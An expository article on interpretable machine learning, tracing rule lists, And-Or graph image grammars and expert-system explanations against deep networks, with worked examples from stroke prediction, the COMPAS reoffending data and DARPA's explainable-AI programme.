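# Rule Lists, And-Or Graphs and Bayesian Program Learning as Interpretable Alternatives to Deep Networks

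## What structured learners are and why they were called explainable

A structured learner is a machine-learning system that learns from examples and produces a set of rules, a grammar or a program that a person can read. A deep network, the kind of system behind most of today's AI, also learns from examples, but it produces a large collection of numerical weights arranged in layers, and reading them explains little. Because of this difference, some researchers in the 2010s hoped that structured learners might give people AI they could check.

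People placed most of this hope in three structured learners. Rule lists make predictions from tables of facts such as medical records. And-Or graphs are grammars for images and events. Bayesian program learning (BPL), a 2015 method, represents a handwritten character as a small drawing program.

### One task, learned four ways

Suppose a computer has to tell a capital T from a capital L. Each image is an eight-by-eight grid of black or white squares, and the training data are images labeled with the correct letter.

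A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the answer. A list trained to tell the letter L from the letter T might read: if ink fills most of the bottom row, answer L; otherwise, if ink fills most of the top row, answer T; otherwise, choose between them at random. Because the rules are checked in order, a smudged image with ink filling most of both rows gets the answer L. Someone had to supply the measurements "ink in the top row" and "ink in the bottom row" before training began.

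A grammar would store the parts of each letter and how they fit together. A T has a bar and a stem that hangs from the middle of the bar; an L has a stem and a foot. The bar may be one long stroke or, in sloppy printing, two short ones, and the grammar gives each alternative a probability. To recognize a letter, the system finds the most probable way to build the image from these parts, so when it outputs T, it also identifies which squares form the bar and which form the stem.

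A program would be a recipe for drawing the letter: start at the upper left, draw to the right, lift the pen, return to the middle of the line, draw downwards, and let each movement wobble a little. The computer recognises a new image by working out which recipe most probably produced it. Searching for a program that accounts for given examples is called program induction.

A small neural network for the same task might have 64 inputs (one per square), two intermediate layers of ten units each, and a single output for the probability of a T. It holds 771 numbers: 650 for the first layer, 110 for the second and 11 for the output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Anyone can inspect all 771 numbers, but except by luck, none of them corresponds to a bar or a stem. Networks in practical use have millions or billions of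 weights. The network's advantage is that nobody had to define rows, strokes or pens for it.

### How a learner chooses between models

Many different rule lists would sort the same pile of letters tolerably well, so a learner needs a way to rank them. Structured learners usually take theirs from Bayesian statistics. The likelihood, p(D | M), is the probability that a model M gives to the observed data D (here, to the correct letters). The prior, p(M), is the probability of the model before anyone has seen the data, and designers commonly set it so that short models start out more probable than long ones. The posterior, p(M | D), is the model's probability once the data are in. Bayes' rule connects them:

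p(M | D) = p(D | M) × p(M) / p(D)

Since p(D) is the same for every candidate, the ranking depends only on likelihood times prior.

The same ranking has a second form, in bits. With an ideal code, recording something of probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A model's description length is its own cost in bits plus the cost of the data given the model:

description length = −log₂ p(M) − log₂ p(D | M)

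The model with the highest posterior is therefore the one with the shortest description. Han and Zhu (2009) relied on this equivalence in *Bottom-Up/Top-Down Image Parsing with Attribute Grammar* when they fitted a grammar to pictures of buildings, hallways and kitchens.

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off between a rule list's length and its accuracy. A short list takes 10 bits to write down. It gives probability 0.9 to its answer on each of 20 images and gets 18 right, so encoding the correct letters takes another 9.4 bits, for a total of 19.4. A longer list takes 25 bits, including extra rules for the two odd images. It gets all 20 right at probability 0.99 each, so the letters take only 0.3 bits, for a total of 25.3. The short list's total is about 6 bits lower, which makes it about 60 times more probable. With 200 images and the same share of odd ones, the totals become 104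 bits for the short list and 28 for the long one, so the long list is more probable.

So the preference for short models guards against memorising chance patterns and tends to keep the result readable as a side effect. But readability is not part of the formula, and when the data are plentiful and complicated, the best model by this measure will be long.

### A stochastic grammar in miniature

Grammars need a little more machinery. Zhu and Mumford (2006), in *A Stochastic Grammar of Images*, the founding survey for And-Or graphs, define a stochastic grammar by five ingredients: a start symbol, symbols that can be rewritten, terminal symbols that cannot, the rewriting rules, and a probability for each rule. Their smallest example is a single symbol with two branches:

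A → ab | cc, with probabilities ρ and 1 − ρ

The vertical bar means that the grammar can replace A with either ab or cc. When the rule is drawn as a graph, an Or-node represents this choice and an And-node represents each joining of parts. The symbols also have a visual meaning. A is a spot in an image where a long bar, such as a tree trunk, crosses the edge of a fence. ab is the interpretation in which the trunk stands in front of the fence, and cc is the one in which the two only meet side by side in the same layer.

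The probability of a complete derivation is the product of the probabilities of the rules it uses. If ρ is 0.7 and a scene contains two such spots, the grammar generates abab with probability 0.49, abcc and ccab with 0.21 each, and cccc with 0.09. When a string has several derivations, its probability is the sum of theirs.

Learning the probabilities is easy if the derivation of each training example is already known. The maximum-likelihood estimate comes from counting, so if 70 of 100 occurrences of A became ab, the estimate of ρ is 0.7. Learning the rules is much harder. In *Unsupervised Structure Learning of Stochastic And-Or Grammars*, Tu, Pavlovskaia and Zhu start from a trivial grammar and change it step by step to raise its posterior probability.

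Rules that refer back to themselves can produce derivations that never end. Zhu and Mumford give the example A → AA | a, where A is replaced by two As with probability ρ and by the terminal symbol a with probability 1 − ρ. When ρ is above one half, As are added faster on average than they are replaced by a, and at ρ = 0.75 only a third of derivations end. Estimating the probabilities from finite examples by maximum likelihood avoids this problem.

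### Expert systems and their traces

The idea that a machine should be able to show its rules is older than any of these learners. MYCIN, a program built by a Stanford group in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, reasoned with if-then rules. One rule, translated into English, is that if an organism is gram-negative and is a coccus, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

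Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how MYCIN explained its reasoning. During a consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the physician types WHY, the program prints the rule it is trying to apply: the organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, so if the infection did not start in hospital, the organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up a level, to the rule that needs this category to identify the organism. The physician can also type HOW to move down a level and see how MYCIN established a fact. For the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the physician's earlier answer.

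Two design choices made this possible. The program kept a tree of its goals and recorded every rule it had tried and the reason for each failure. Its rules used a library of only 60 basic functions, each with a template for turning it into English, so printing a rule was enough to explain a step. The feature began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project's own history, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language Lisp, and the group then realised that an English version would partly justify the program's question to a doctor.

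However, the traces showed which rule fired without showing why the rule was true, because MYCIN contained none of the underlying medical knowledge that linked a rule's conditions to its conclusion. Students, unlike specialists, could not fill in that link themselves. William Clancey, who worked on the explanations, had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". More than a decade later, he decided that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate.

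Human experts had supplied MYCIN's rules, and the program had learned none of them. XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computer systems, shows how much work it can take to maintain such rules. Soloway and colleagues (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that in seven years XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. It performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to modify, even though anyone could read any individual rule.

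### From opaque learners to DARPA's call

Systems that learned from data removed most of this hand labour and handled messy inputs better. Unlike the expert systems they displaced, support vector machines, random forests and eventually deep networks did not produce a printable chain of inferences. In 2012 a deep network won by a wide margin in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. After that, the most accurate vision systems were also among the hardest to inspect.

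By 2016 opacity had also become a public issue, and not only for deep networks. The news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions, of racial bias. Outsiders could not settle the matter by inspecting the formula, because it was secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it hidden.

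The US defence research agency DARPA published its call for research on the problem, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on 10 August 2016. It gives much the same history: early systems could produce a trace of their inferences but "proved too expensive to build" and were too brittle for the real world, and their successors were more effective but less explainable. The research was meant to help people who must act on a machine's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of its alerts to pursue. The call proposed three strategies.

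- **Deep explanation** keeps the deep network and changes it, or adds to it, so that it learns features people can name. One suggestion was to train a second network to write explanations of the first, in the way that networks already wrote captions for photographs.
- **Interpretable models** replaces the network with a method that learns "more structured, interpretable, or causal models".
- **Model induction** treats any existing model as a black box, feeds it varied inputs, and infers a simpler approximate model from its outputs.

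Structured learners fall under the second strategy. DARPA's examples were Bayesian rule lists, which Letham and colleagues had used to predict strokes; Bayesian program learning; models of causal relationships; and stochastic grammars, including an And-Or grammar for recognising people's poses and attributes. The agency justified funding such techniques on the ground that they are inherently more explainable, "even if their performance is less than optimal". It offered no evidence that they are more explainable, and in the same document it called measuring the effectiveness of explanations "a research challenge in its own right". The programme thus assumed that rules and grammars were explainable, and later tested its systems with human users.

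### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

The second and third strategies can both produce a short list of rules. In a readable model, a person can inspect the model's own form, and the rules shown are the ones that produce the answer. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, and its rules only approximate what the model does.

A rule can predict a network's answers well and still describe its computation wrongly. An analyst might run the network with 771 weights on a thousand images and find that the rule "ink in the top row means T" matches its answers 95 per cent of the time. But the network may be responding to the empty lower right corner, which goes with a T just as reliably in these images. If so, the rule and the network will give different answers for an image with a full top row and a blot in that corner.

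Rudin argues that an explanation that agreed with the black box everywhere could replace it, while one that agrees 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user does not know which. Her example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race mattered in that model, and concluded that race mattered in COMPAS. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can approximate one that does not. Her argument is a reason not to treat an approximation as the mechanism, but it does not establish how well people understand a readable model. That will depend on the model's length and on the reader, as XCON's maintainers found.

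### The chart

The picture most people remember from the programme is a chart that its manager, David Gunning, showed to prospective applicants the day after the call came out. The chart, from the slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), plots prediction accuracy on the vertical axis against explainability on the horizontal axis. Deep learning is at the upper left and decision trees are at the lower right, with random forests, support vector machines, Bayesian networks and several other methods between them. And-Or graphs are among these, labelled AOGs, but rule lists and Bayesian program learning do not appear.

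The chart is not based on experimental data. Its axes have no units, and the slides label it "notional". In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha again called it a "notional graph" and wrote only that there "seems to be" a tension between performance and explainability, whereas the call had stated "an inherent tension" as fact. Rudin, who disputes the trade-off it shows, reproduces the chart as a "fictional depiction" and objects that it looks like the result of testing several algorithms on one dataset. Later slides by DARPA's Matt Turek, *Explainable AI*, include the chart, still labeled "notional", with its methods now dated "circa 2016".

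## Learning rule lists

Applying a rule list takes seconds, but finding a good one is hard. Each rule has an if-part, called its condition, which may combine several tests, as in "has diabetes and is over 60". A learner can form about 25 billion five-rule lists from 122 candidate conditions, counting different orders as different lists. Pellegrina and Vandin (2024), in *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling*, note that finding the best short list is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every dataset.

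### Greedy covering

The oldest algorithms for learning rule lists, known as greedy covering or separate-and-conquer, build a list from the top, one rule at a time. They find the condition that best predicts a single outcome, make it the next rule, remove the cases it covers, and repeat with the rest. When no useful condition is left, a default rule assigns the remaining cases their most common outcome.

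Here are ten invented parcel deliveries.

| Delivery | Large parcel | Snow | Remote address | Monday | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | no | late |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | no | late |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no | late |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | no | late |
| 5 | no | yes | no | yes | late |
| 6 | no | no | yes | yes | late |
| 7 | no | no | no | yes | on time |
| 8 | no | no | no | yes | on time |
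| 9 | no | no | no | no | on time |
| 10 | no | no | no | no | on time |

"Large parcel" covers four deliveries, all late. "Snow" and "remote address" each cover three, all late. "Monday" covers two late deliveries and two that arrived on time. If the learner picks the purest condition and breaks ties by the number of cases covered, its first rule is "if the parcel is large, predict late". The learner then removes deliveries 1 to 4, which this rule covers. Of the remaining six, snow covers only delivery 5 and remote address only delivery 6, so the learner adds a rule for each. The finished list predicts late for a large parcel, then for snow, then for a remote address, and defaults to "on time".

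This list gets all ten deliveries right, but its first rule is unnecessary. Every large parcel in the table also went through snow or to a remote address, so the other two rules are enough. Greedy covering keeps the first rule because it picks that rule before the other two exist and never removes a rule it has added.

If the user allows only two rules, the wasted rule causes the greedy list to get delivery 6 wrong, while the list made of snow and remote address still gets every delivery right. If each rule must cover at least two cases, a common safeguard against chance patterns, the greedy learner stops after its first rule and gets two deliveries wrong.

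Ronald Rivest introduced rule lists, which he called decision lists, in 1987, along with a greedy procedure of this kind. He proved that if some list with conditions of limited size fits every training case, the procedure will find such a list. The proof doesn't guarantee that the list will be short, and in real data often no list fits every case. Rivest also compared lists with decision trees, which sort cases through branching questions. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) explains that lists with at most k tests per condition can express everything that trees of depth k can, and more.

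Later greedy learners handled noise better. CN2, which Peter Clark and Tim Niblett published in 1989, accepts a rule that is wrong on some of the cases it covers if the pattern is statistically significant. William Cohen's RIPPER (1995) prunes each new rule on held-out data, then revises the complete set. That revision may well catch the useless rule about large parcels. But RIPPER still has no overall measure to optimise. *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists* (Proença and van Leeuwen, 2019) finds this weakness in the classic decision-tree learners too. Such methods depend on heuristics and on settings that the user has to tune.

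### Bayesian Rule Lists

*Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) presents Bayesian Rule Lists, a method that ranks complete rule lists by their posterior probability.

A data-mining algorithm first collects every condition that covers at least a chosen share of the cases and has at most a chosen number of tests. The learner then only has to select from these conditions and order them. *Directional Decision Lists* (2015) points out that mining takes computing time that greedy learners do not need. Mining also drops every rare condition, even if it predicts the outcome well.

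Next comes the prior. For a list d with m rules, where rule j has a condition aⱼ made up of cⱼ tests, the prior is

p(d) = p(m) × ∏ⱼ p(cⱼ) × p(aⱼ | cⱼ)

The user chooses λ, roughly the expected number of rules, and η, roughly the expected number of tests per rule. The list length m follows a Poisson distribution, with p(m) proportional to λᵐ / m!, and the number of tests cⱼ in rule j follows another, with p(cⱼ) proportional to η^cⱼ / cⱼ!. Both distributions include only sizes that the stock of conditions allows. Unused conditions with the same number of tests are equally probable.

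The likelihood needs only counts. Suppose that a rule decides s cases with the outcome of interest and n cases without it. The rule's true risk θ is unknown, and the method starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaging θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ over all these values gives s! n! / (s + n + 1)!. The likelihood of the whole list is the product of these terms, including one for the default line:

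p(y | x, d) = ∏ⱼ sⱼ! nⱼ! / (sⱼ + nⱼ + 1)!

Here y stands for the outcomes and x for the features of the cases. The general formula, for any number of outcomes, is

p(y | x, d) = ∏ⱼ [Γ(A) / Γ(Nⱼ + A)] × ∏ₗ [Γ(Nⱼₗ + αₗ) / Γ(αₗ)]

Nⱼₗ is the number of cases with outcome l that rule j decides, and Nⱼ is the total over all outcomes. Each αₗ acts like a count of imaginary earlier cases with outcome l, and A is the sum of the αₗ. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial, with Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole numbers n. With two outcomes and every αₗ set to 1, the general formula reduces to the simpler one.

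In the delivery table, the two-rule list has three late deliveries under snow, three under remote address and four on-time deliveries under the default. Its likelihood is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/5, or 1/80. The greedy list's counts are four, one, one and four, so its likelihood is 1/5 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/5, or 1/100. The likelihood therefore slightly favors the shorter list. With λ = 3, the prior gives lengths of two and three equal probability, but the probability of drawing each list's conditions in order is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12 for the short list and 1/24 for the greedy one. Combining the likelihood and the prior makes the short list 2.5 times as probable as the greedy one.

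Thousands of candidate conditions produce too many possible lists to score, so the last step is sampling. The algorithm starts from a random list and repeatedly proposes moving a rule, adding one from the stock, or removing one. It accepts changes that raise the posterior and sometimes accepts ones that lower it, with a correction for how often it would propose the reverse change. If it runs for long enough, it visits each list in proportion to that list's posterior probability. Because it can remove an early rule after adding later ones, it can undo the mistake in the delivery example.

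Letham and colleagues report the most probable list among the sampled lists of roughly average length and rule size. The most probable list overall may be much shorter than a typical one, because there are far more long lists than short ones, so each long list has a smaller share of the prior. Averaging the predictions of all the sampled lists is often more accurate, but it doesn't produce a single list to read.

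One test with a known answer used final positions in noughts and crosses, where the task is to tell whether X has won. A list of eight rules, one for each winning line, classifies every position correctly. Bayesian Rule Lists found this list in every run, while the greedy tree learners CART and C5.0 reached 90 and 94 per cent accuracy, although a tree can also represent the perfect answer. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because its priors were set for eight rules with three conditions each, exactly as in the solution.

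### The stroke study

The main application was medical. People with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, have a raised risk of stroke, and doctors often estimate that risk with a score called CHADS₂. The score gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, age of 75 or more, and diabetes, and two for an earlier stroke or similar event. Letham and colleagues wanted a model about as simple as CHADS₂, but learned from data.

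They took the insurance records of 12,586 Medicaid patients with atrial fibrillation, of whom 1,786 (14 per cent) had a stroke within a year of the diagnosis. The features were 4,146 drugs and medical conditions, each marked as present or absent in the patient's history, plus sex and age. Mining kept conditions with at most two tests that applied to at least a tenth of the patients, about 2,200 in all. The prior expected three rules with one test each. One of the resulting lists was:

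| Rule, in order | Stroke risk within a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8–63.8% |
| Cerebrovascular disorder (a sign of an earlier stroke) | 47.8% | 44.8–50.7% |
| Transient ischaemic attack ("mini-stroke") | 23.8% | 19.5–28.4% |
| Narrowed or blocked carotid artery, without infarction | 15.8% | 12.2–19.6% |
| Altered consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2–20.2% |
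| Aged 70 or under | 4.6% | 3.9–5.4% |
| Everyone else | 8.7% | 7.9–9.6% |

Each risk is (s + 1) / (s + n + 2) in the notation above, which is close to the observed frequency among the patients whom the rule decides. The list agrees with medical knowledge, since the rules in its top half are mostly about past strokes, in order of severity.

Each rule applies only to patients whom no earlier rule covers. The 23.8 per cent is therefore the risk for patients who have had a mini-stroke and whom neither of the first two rules covers, not for everyone who has had one. The risks need not fall steadily down the list, as the fourth and fifth lines show. A variant called falling rule lists forces them to, so that the patients at highest risk always come first. Experiments with readers are needed to test whether people read the lists correctly.

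The study measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had a stroke gets a higher predicted risk than one who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The figures are averages over five tests, each on a different fifth of the patients.

| Method | AUC | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all sampled rule lists | 0.775 | 21 |
| Random forest | 0.774 | 699 |
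| Logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.05 |
| Single rule list | 0.756 | 21 |
| Support vector machine | 0.753 | 303 |
| CHADS₂ | 0.721 | none |
| Decision trees (CART and C5.0) | 0.704 each | 13 and 3 |
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc, an extension of CHADS₂ | 0.677 | none |

The single list clearly beat the other models that a doctor could use on paper, and it came within 0.02 of the random forest. The averaged version tied with the random forest but was unreadable. Logistic regression, which trained in about three seconds, also did slightly better than the single list.

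The rule list's advantage over CHADS₂ also calls for some caution, because the creators of CHADS₂ had calibrated it on 1,733 Medicare patients, whereas the rule list was trained and tested on the same Medicaid database. When Letham and colleagues repeated the study on only the 4,218 men, the list scored 0.738 and CHADS₂ 0.730, a gap much smaller than the variation between rounds. Among the 8,368 women, the list scored 0.747 and CHADS₂ 0.717.

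### Proving that no better list exists

Sampling can find a good list without giving any idea of whether a better one exists. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, designed an algorithm called CORELS that settles the matter. It too works from a fixed stock of conditions, but its score is simpler:

objective = share of training cases misclassified + penalty × number of rules

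The default line carries no penalty. With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, a rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1 per cent of the training cases.

CORELS builds lists from the top and uses a method called branch and bound to avoid most of the work. The first rule that applies to a case decides it, so rules added further down can never undo an error made higher up. Every list that begins with a given series of rules must therefore have an objective of at least

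lower bound = share of all cases that these rules misclassify + penalty × number of these rules

If this bound is no better than the score of the best complete list found so far, CORELS discards every list that starts with these opening rules.

The delivery table shows how much this saves. Its four conditions can form 65 lists, including the empty one. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 and the search has already found the list made of snow and remote address, which has no errors and an objective of 0.10.

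The condition "Monday" covers two late deliveries and two punctual ones, so any list that begins with it gets at least two of the ten deliveries wrong, whatever its first rule predicts. The bound for these lists is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, which is worse than 0.10, so all 16 can be discarded.

"Large parcel" is harder to eliminate because it makes no errors, so its bound is 0.05. On its own it leaves deliveries 5 and 6 to a default of "on time", which gives an objective of 0.25. Any longer list that starts with it needs at least one more rule, which raises the minimum to 0.10. That can at best tie with the best list so far, so CORELS also discards the 15 longer lists, including the greedy learner's. It has now evaluated or discarded nearly half of the lists after looking at two conditions.

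CORELS has several other shortcuts. Each rule in an optimal list must decide a share of the cases at least as large as the per-rule penalty, since otherwise deleting the rule would improve the objective. When two openings contain the same conditions in a different order, CORELS keeps only the better one. And if several cases have identical features but different outcomes, every list will get some of them wrong, so the algorithm can add those unavoidable errors to its bound.

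This last shortcut mattered most on the Florida crime data described below, which offered 122 candidate conditions. CORELS took about a minute on average with the shortcut, but without it the runs filled about 250 gigabytes of memory and had to stop unfinished after more than two hours. On a laptop, the full algorithm examined 28 million list openings in 36 seconds. Angelino and colleagues estimate that checking every list of up to ten rules would have taken 21 million years. CORELS usually reached the best list within a second or so and spent the rest of the time proving that it was the best.

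The certificate guarantees only that no list built from the same candidate conditions has a lower objective on the same training data. A better list might use a condition that mining left out, and a list with a slightly worse objective might do better on new cases.

Longer lists also take much longer to certify. On a set of New York police stops with 46 candidate conditions, a penalty of 0.04 gave a two-rule list in under a second. A penalty of 0.01 gave three rules in 70 seconds, and a penalty of 0.0025 gave six to ten rules in about 27 minutes.

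### Predicting reoffending in Florida

The best-known result from CORELS concerns COMPAS, the secret score that ProPublica had accused of racial bias. ProPublica's data cover people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. Angelino and colleagues used the 6,907 records with no missing data and predicted whether each person would face a new criminal charge within two years, as 46 per cent did. The most common list had three rules:

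- if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes;
- otherwise, if aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, predict yes;
- otherwise, if there are more than three prior offences, predict yes;
- otherwise, predict no.

Over ten rounds of testing, lists like this one were right 66.5 per cent of the time. COMPAS, which can involve more than 130 questions, was right 66.0 per cent when medium and high scores counted as predictions of reoffending. The difference is well within the variation between rounds. A shorter list that used only age and prior offences was about as accurate.

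This is strong evidence that the secret score did not improve accuracy on this yes-or-no question, but weaker evidence about rule lists in general. Predicting "no" for everyone would have been right about 54 per cent of the time, so neither method is impressive. Random forests, support vector machines and six other learners did no better, which suggests that the data limited them all. When so many different models perform alike (in technical terms, when the Rashomon set is large), finding a readable one among them is less surprising. The test also used a single cut-off, so it did not measure how well COMPAS's ten levels rank people by risk.

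The list did help clarify the dispute about race. Both COMPAS and CORELS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones, and wrongly predicted no reoffending more often for white defendants. The list does not use race, and no optimal list included it even when the researchers offered it as a candidate condition. Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more recorded crimes (4.4 against 2.6), and a rule about prior offences carries that difference into the predictions. Anyone can see this from the three rules and then argue about whether it is fair to use prior offences at all. The researchers do not claim that the list is fair, and they warn that it is not a causal model and so cannot be used to make policy.

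### Larger datasets

CORELS can handle many cases but not many features. It learned from 566,839 records of New York police stops, but with only 28 candidate conditions, each consisting of one test. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, also judge that the method suits data with few features, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features.

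One option is to give up the guarantee. In 2017 Hongyu Yang, Rudin and Margo Seltzer published Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists, a faster successor to the stroke method, and CORELS built on some of its bounds. Proença and van Leeuwen returned to greedy search, but they scored the list as a whole, by its description length in bits. Their program, Classy, handles more than two outcomes and large sets of conditions, and needs almost no tuning. On a set of 101 animals in seven classes, it found four rules that were right for 87 per cent of the test animals. The list first separates out animals without a backbone, then those that do not breathe, those with feathers and those that give no milk, and it classifies the rest as mammals.

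Pellegrina and Vandin kept a guarantee, in a looser form. Their method, SamRuLe, draws a random sample of the cases and runs CORELS on the sample. With high probability, the resulting list satisfies

objective ≤ best + ε × max(best, θ)

where "best" is the lowest objective possible on the full data, and the user chooses ε and θ. The sample size this requires grows roughly in proportion to

[k z ln(2ed/z) + 2 + ln(1/δ)] / (ε² θ)

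for lists of up to k rules with up to z tests each, d features, and a probability δ of failure (e is the constant 2.718...). The number of cases in the full dataset does not appear in the formula at all. For their largest dataset, 11 million simulated particle collisions, the exact version of the formula asks for only about 30,000 cases at the settings they used in their comparison with other fast methods (ε = 0.5 and θ = 0.025).

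SamRuLe was up to a hundred times faster than CORELS, partly because of how the test was set up. Six of the eight datasets were too small to be a challenge, so Pellegrina and Vandin copied every case in them 100 or 200 times. One of these, a census dataset for predicting income, originally had 32,561 cases, and the formula gives a sample size of about the same number. The speedup on that dataset comes from not processing the copies.

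On the income data, the lists were much closer to optimal than the guarantee required. The lowest possible objective was 0.176, and the guarantee at those settings allowed values up to 0.264, but the worst list in ten runs scored 0.1775. Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists scored 0.238 on the same data because it missed the most useful feature, income from capital gains. RIPPER did not finish within 12 hours on two of the datasets.

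All these methods expect yes-or-no features, so somebody has to decide beforehand where to cut a number such as age or blood pressure. Xu, Walter and Vreeken (2025), in *Neural Rule Lists*, remove this step by training a rule list in the way that people train neural networks, with many small adjustments that each reduce the error. That requires smooth functions, so their method, NeuRules, replaces the test "x lies between a and b" with

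1 / (1 + e^((a − x)/t) + e^((x − b)/t))

The number t, called the temperature, controls how blurred the limits are. For the test "aged between 18 and 30" and a person of 31, the formula gives 0.38 at t = 2, so the person partly passes, and training can raise the upper limit to 32 if that helps. At t = 0.1 the formula gives almost zero. Training begins with a high temperature and gradually lowers it until each test is a plain yes or no. NeuRules learns the order of the rules in a similar way, by giving each rule an adjustable priority.

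Xu and colleagues compared methods on 22 datasets with two outcomes, allowing at most ten rules. They report an average F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses) of 0.79 for NeuRules, 0.76 for Classy, 0.73 for both RIPPER and Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists, and 0.63 for CORELS. Learning the cut-offs accounts for part of NeuRules' lead, since fixing them in advance lowered its score by 0.03 to 0.04.

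The figure for CORELS is doubtful. CORELS did not finish within 24 hours on several datasets, and on one set of malware data it scored 0.07 where a simple greedy learner scored 0.92. A method that provably finds the best list on its training data should not lose by that much if both choose from the same conditions, so the settings or the candidate conditions probably caused the low score. NeuRules requires the user to fix the number of rules in advance.

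Other recent work has changed what the learner optimises or given up the list format. Vidal and Ferry describe a 2021 method that uses a general-purpose logic solver to minimise the total number of tests instead of the number of rules, without mining conditions first. They also describe a 2025 method that generates rules as needed and handles large datasets, but adds up the contributions of many rules. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (November 2026) also proposes fuzzy rules whose evidence adds up. A reader of such models cannot stop at the first rule that applies, because several rules may have contributed to the answer.

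### Features that already mean something

Every dataset in this section came with features that a person could understand. Doctors had made the diagnoses in the stroke records, and courts had counted the prior offences in the Florida data. People had therefore done much of the difficult interpretation before any algorithm was trained, and the learned rules are readable largely because they use these features.

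Images don't come with ready-made measurements. In the eight-by-eight pictures of letters, a rule about "ink in the top row" works because somebody defined that measurement. A learner given only the 64 squares might produce "if the third square of the top row and the fifth square of the bottom row are black, answer T". Anyone can read that rule, but they learn little from it about what a T is, and the rule may fail as soon as the letter moves one square to the right. Adding rules for every position would make the list very long. This kind of list also cannot express that one stroke hangs from the middle of another, which requires a grammar or rules in first-order logic.

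The search also becomes unmanageable. A 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph contains 150,528 numbers. Even with a single cut-off for each number, there are about 11 billion possible conditions that combine two tests, compared with about 2,200 candidate conditions in the stroke study.

Xu and colleagues suggest extending their method to images by adding functions that first extract meaningful concepts. At present, a deep network would be the obvious choice for those functions. The list could then classify a picture containing a wheel and a windscreen as a car, but the network would still identify the wheel using weights that nobody can interpret.

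## And-Or graphs as grammars for images

Researchers were writing grammars for images decades before And-Or graphs. In the 1970s and early 1980s, K. S. Fu and colleagues treated a picture as a kind of sentence whose words were shapes. One of Fu's diagrams splits a scene of two blocks in a room into objects and background, the background into wall and floor, and each block into its visible faces. Sideways links show that the floor supports the blocks and that certain surfaces touch. Zhu and Mumford describe this diagram as "exactly the sort of parse graph that we are pursuing today".

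The work stalled because computers could not reliably extract symbols from pixels. In a photograph, the edge of a table can fade out partway along, and a shadow can create an edge where no object ends. A parser that starts from the wrong symbols will build the wrong structure, however good its grammar is. According to Han and Zhu, researchers therefore applied their parsers mostly to diagrams and artificial images.

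Zhu and Mumford call the distance between pixels and symbols the semantic gap. They mention two other obstacles. A general vision system would need to store knowledge of at least 3,000 kinds of object, an estimate that the psychologist Irving Biederman reached by counting nouns on random pages of a dictionary. Computers also had very little memory. Takeo Kanade, who worked on image parsing in the 1970s, recalled having 64K. For about 25 years, most of the field turned to methods that compared the appearance of image patches without using a grammar.

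Zhu and Mumford proposed two main ways to close the gap between symbols and pixels in 2006. First, the lowest symbols became statistical models of small image patches, which a program could match to pixels with some degree of confidence. Second, larger structures could help settle doubtful cases. For example, a faint line counts for more if it lies exactly where a table should have its fourth edge.

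### The six parts of an And-Or graph

Formally, an And-Or graph is a list of six parts, ⟨S, N, T, R, Σ, P⟩:

- S is the root node, which stands for a whole scene or a category of object.
- N is the set of nodes that can be split further. It contains the And-nodes, which divide a thing into parts, and the Or-nodes, which choose among alternatives.
- T is the set of terminal nodes.
- R is the set of relations between nodes.
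- Σ is the set of all configurations that the grammar can generate.
- P is the probability model.

The rewriting rules of an ordinary grammar have no letter of their own here, because the And-nodes and Or-nodes already contain them.

Each Or-node v has a switch variable ω(v), which takes a value from 1 to the number of alternatives. Setting the switches from the root downwards turns the And-Or graph into a parse graph for one image. If the choices higher up leave an Or-node out of the parse graph, its switch has the value ∅ (empty).

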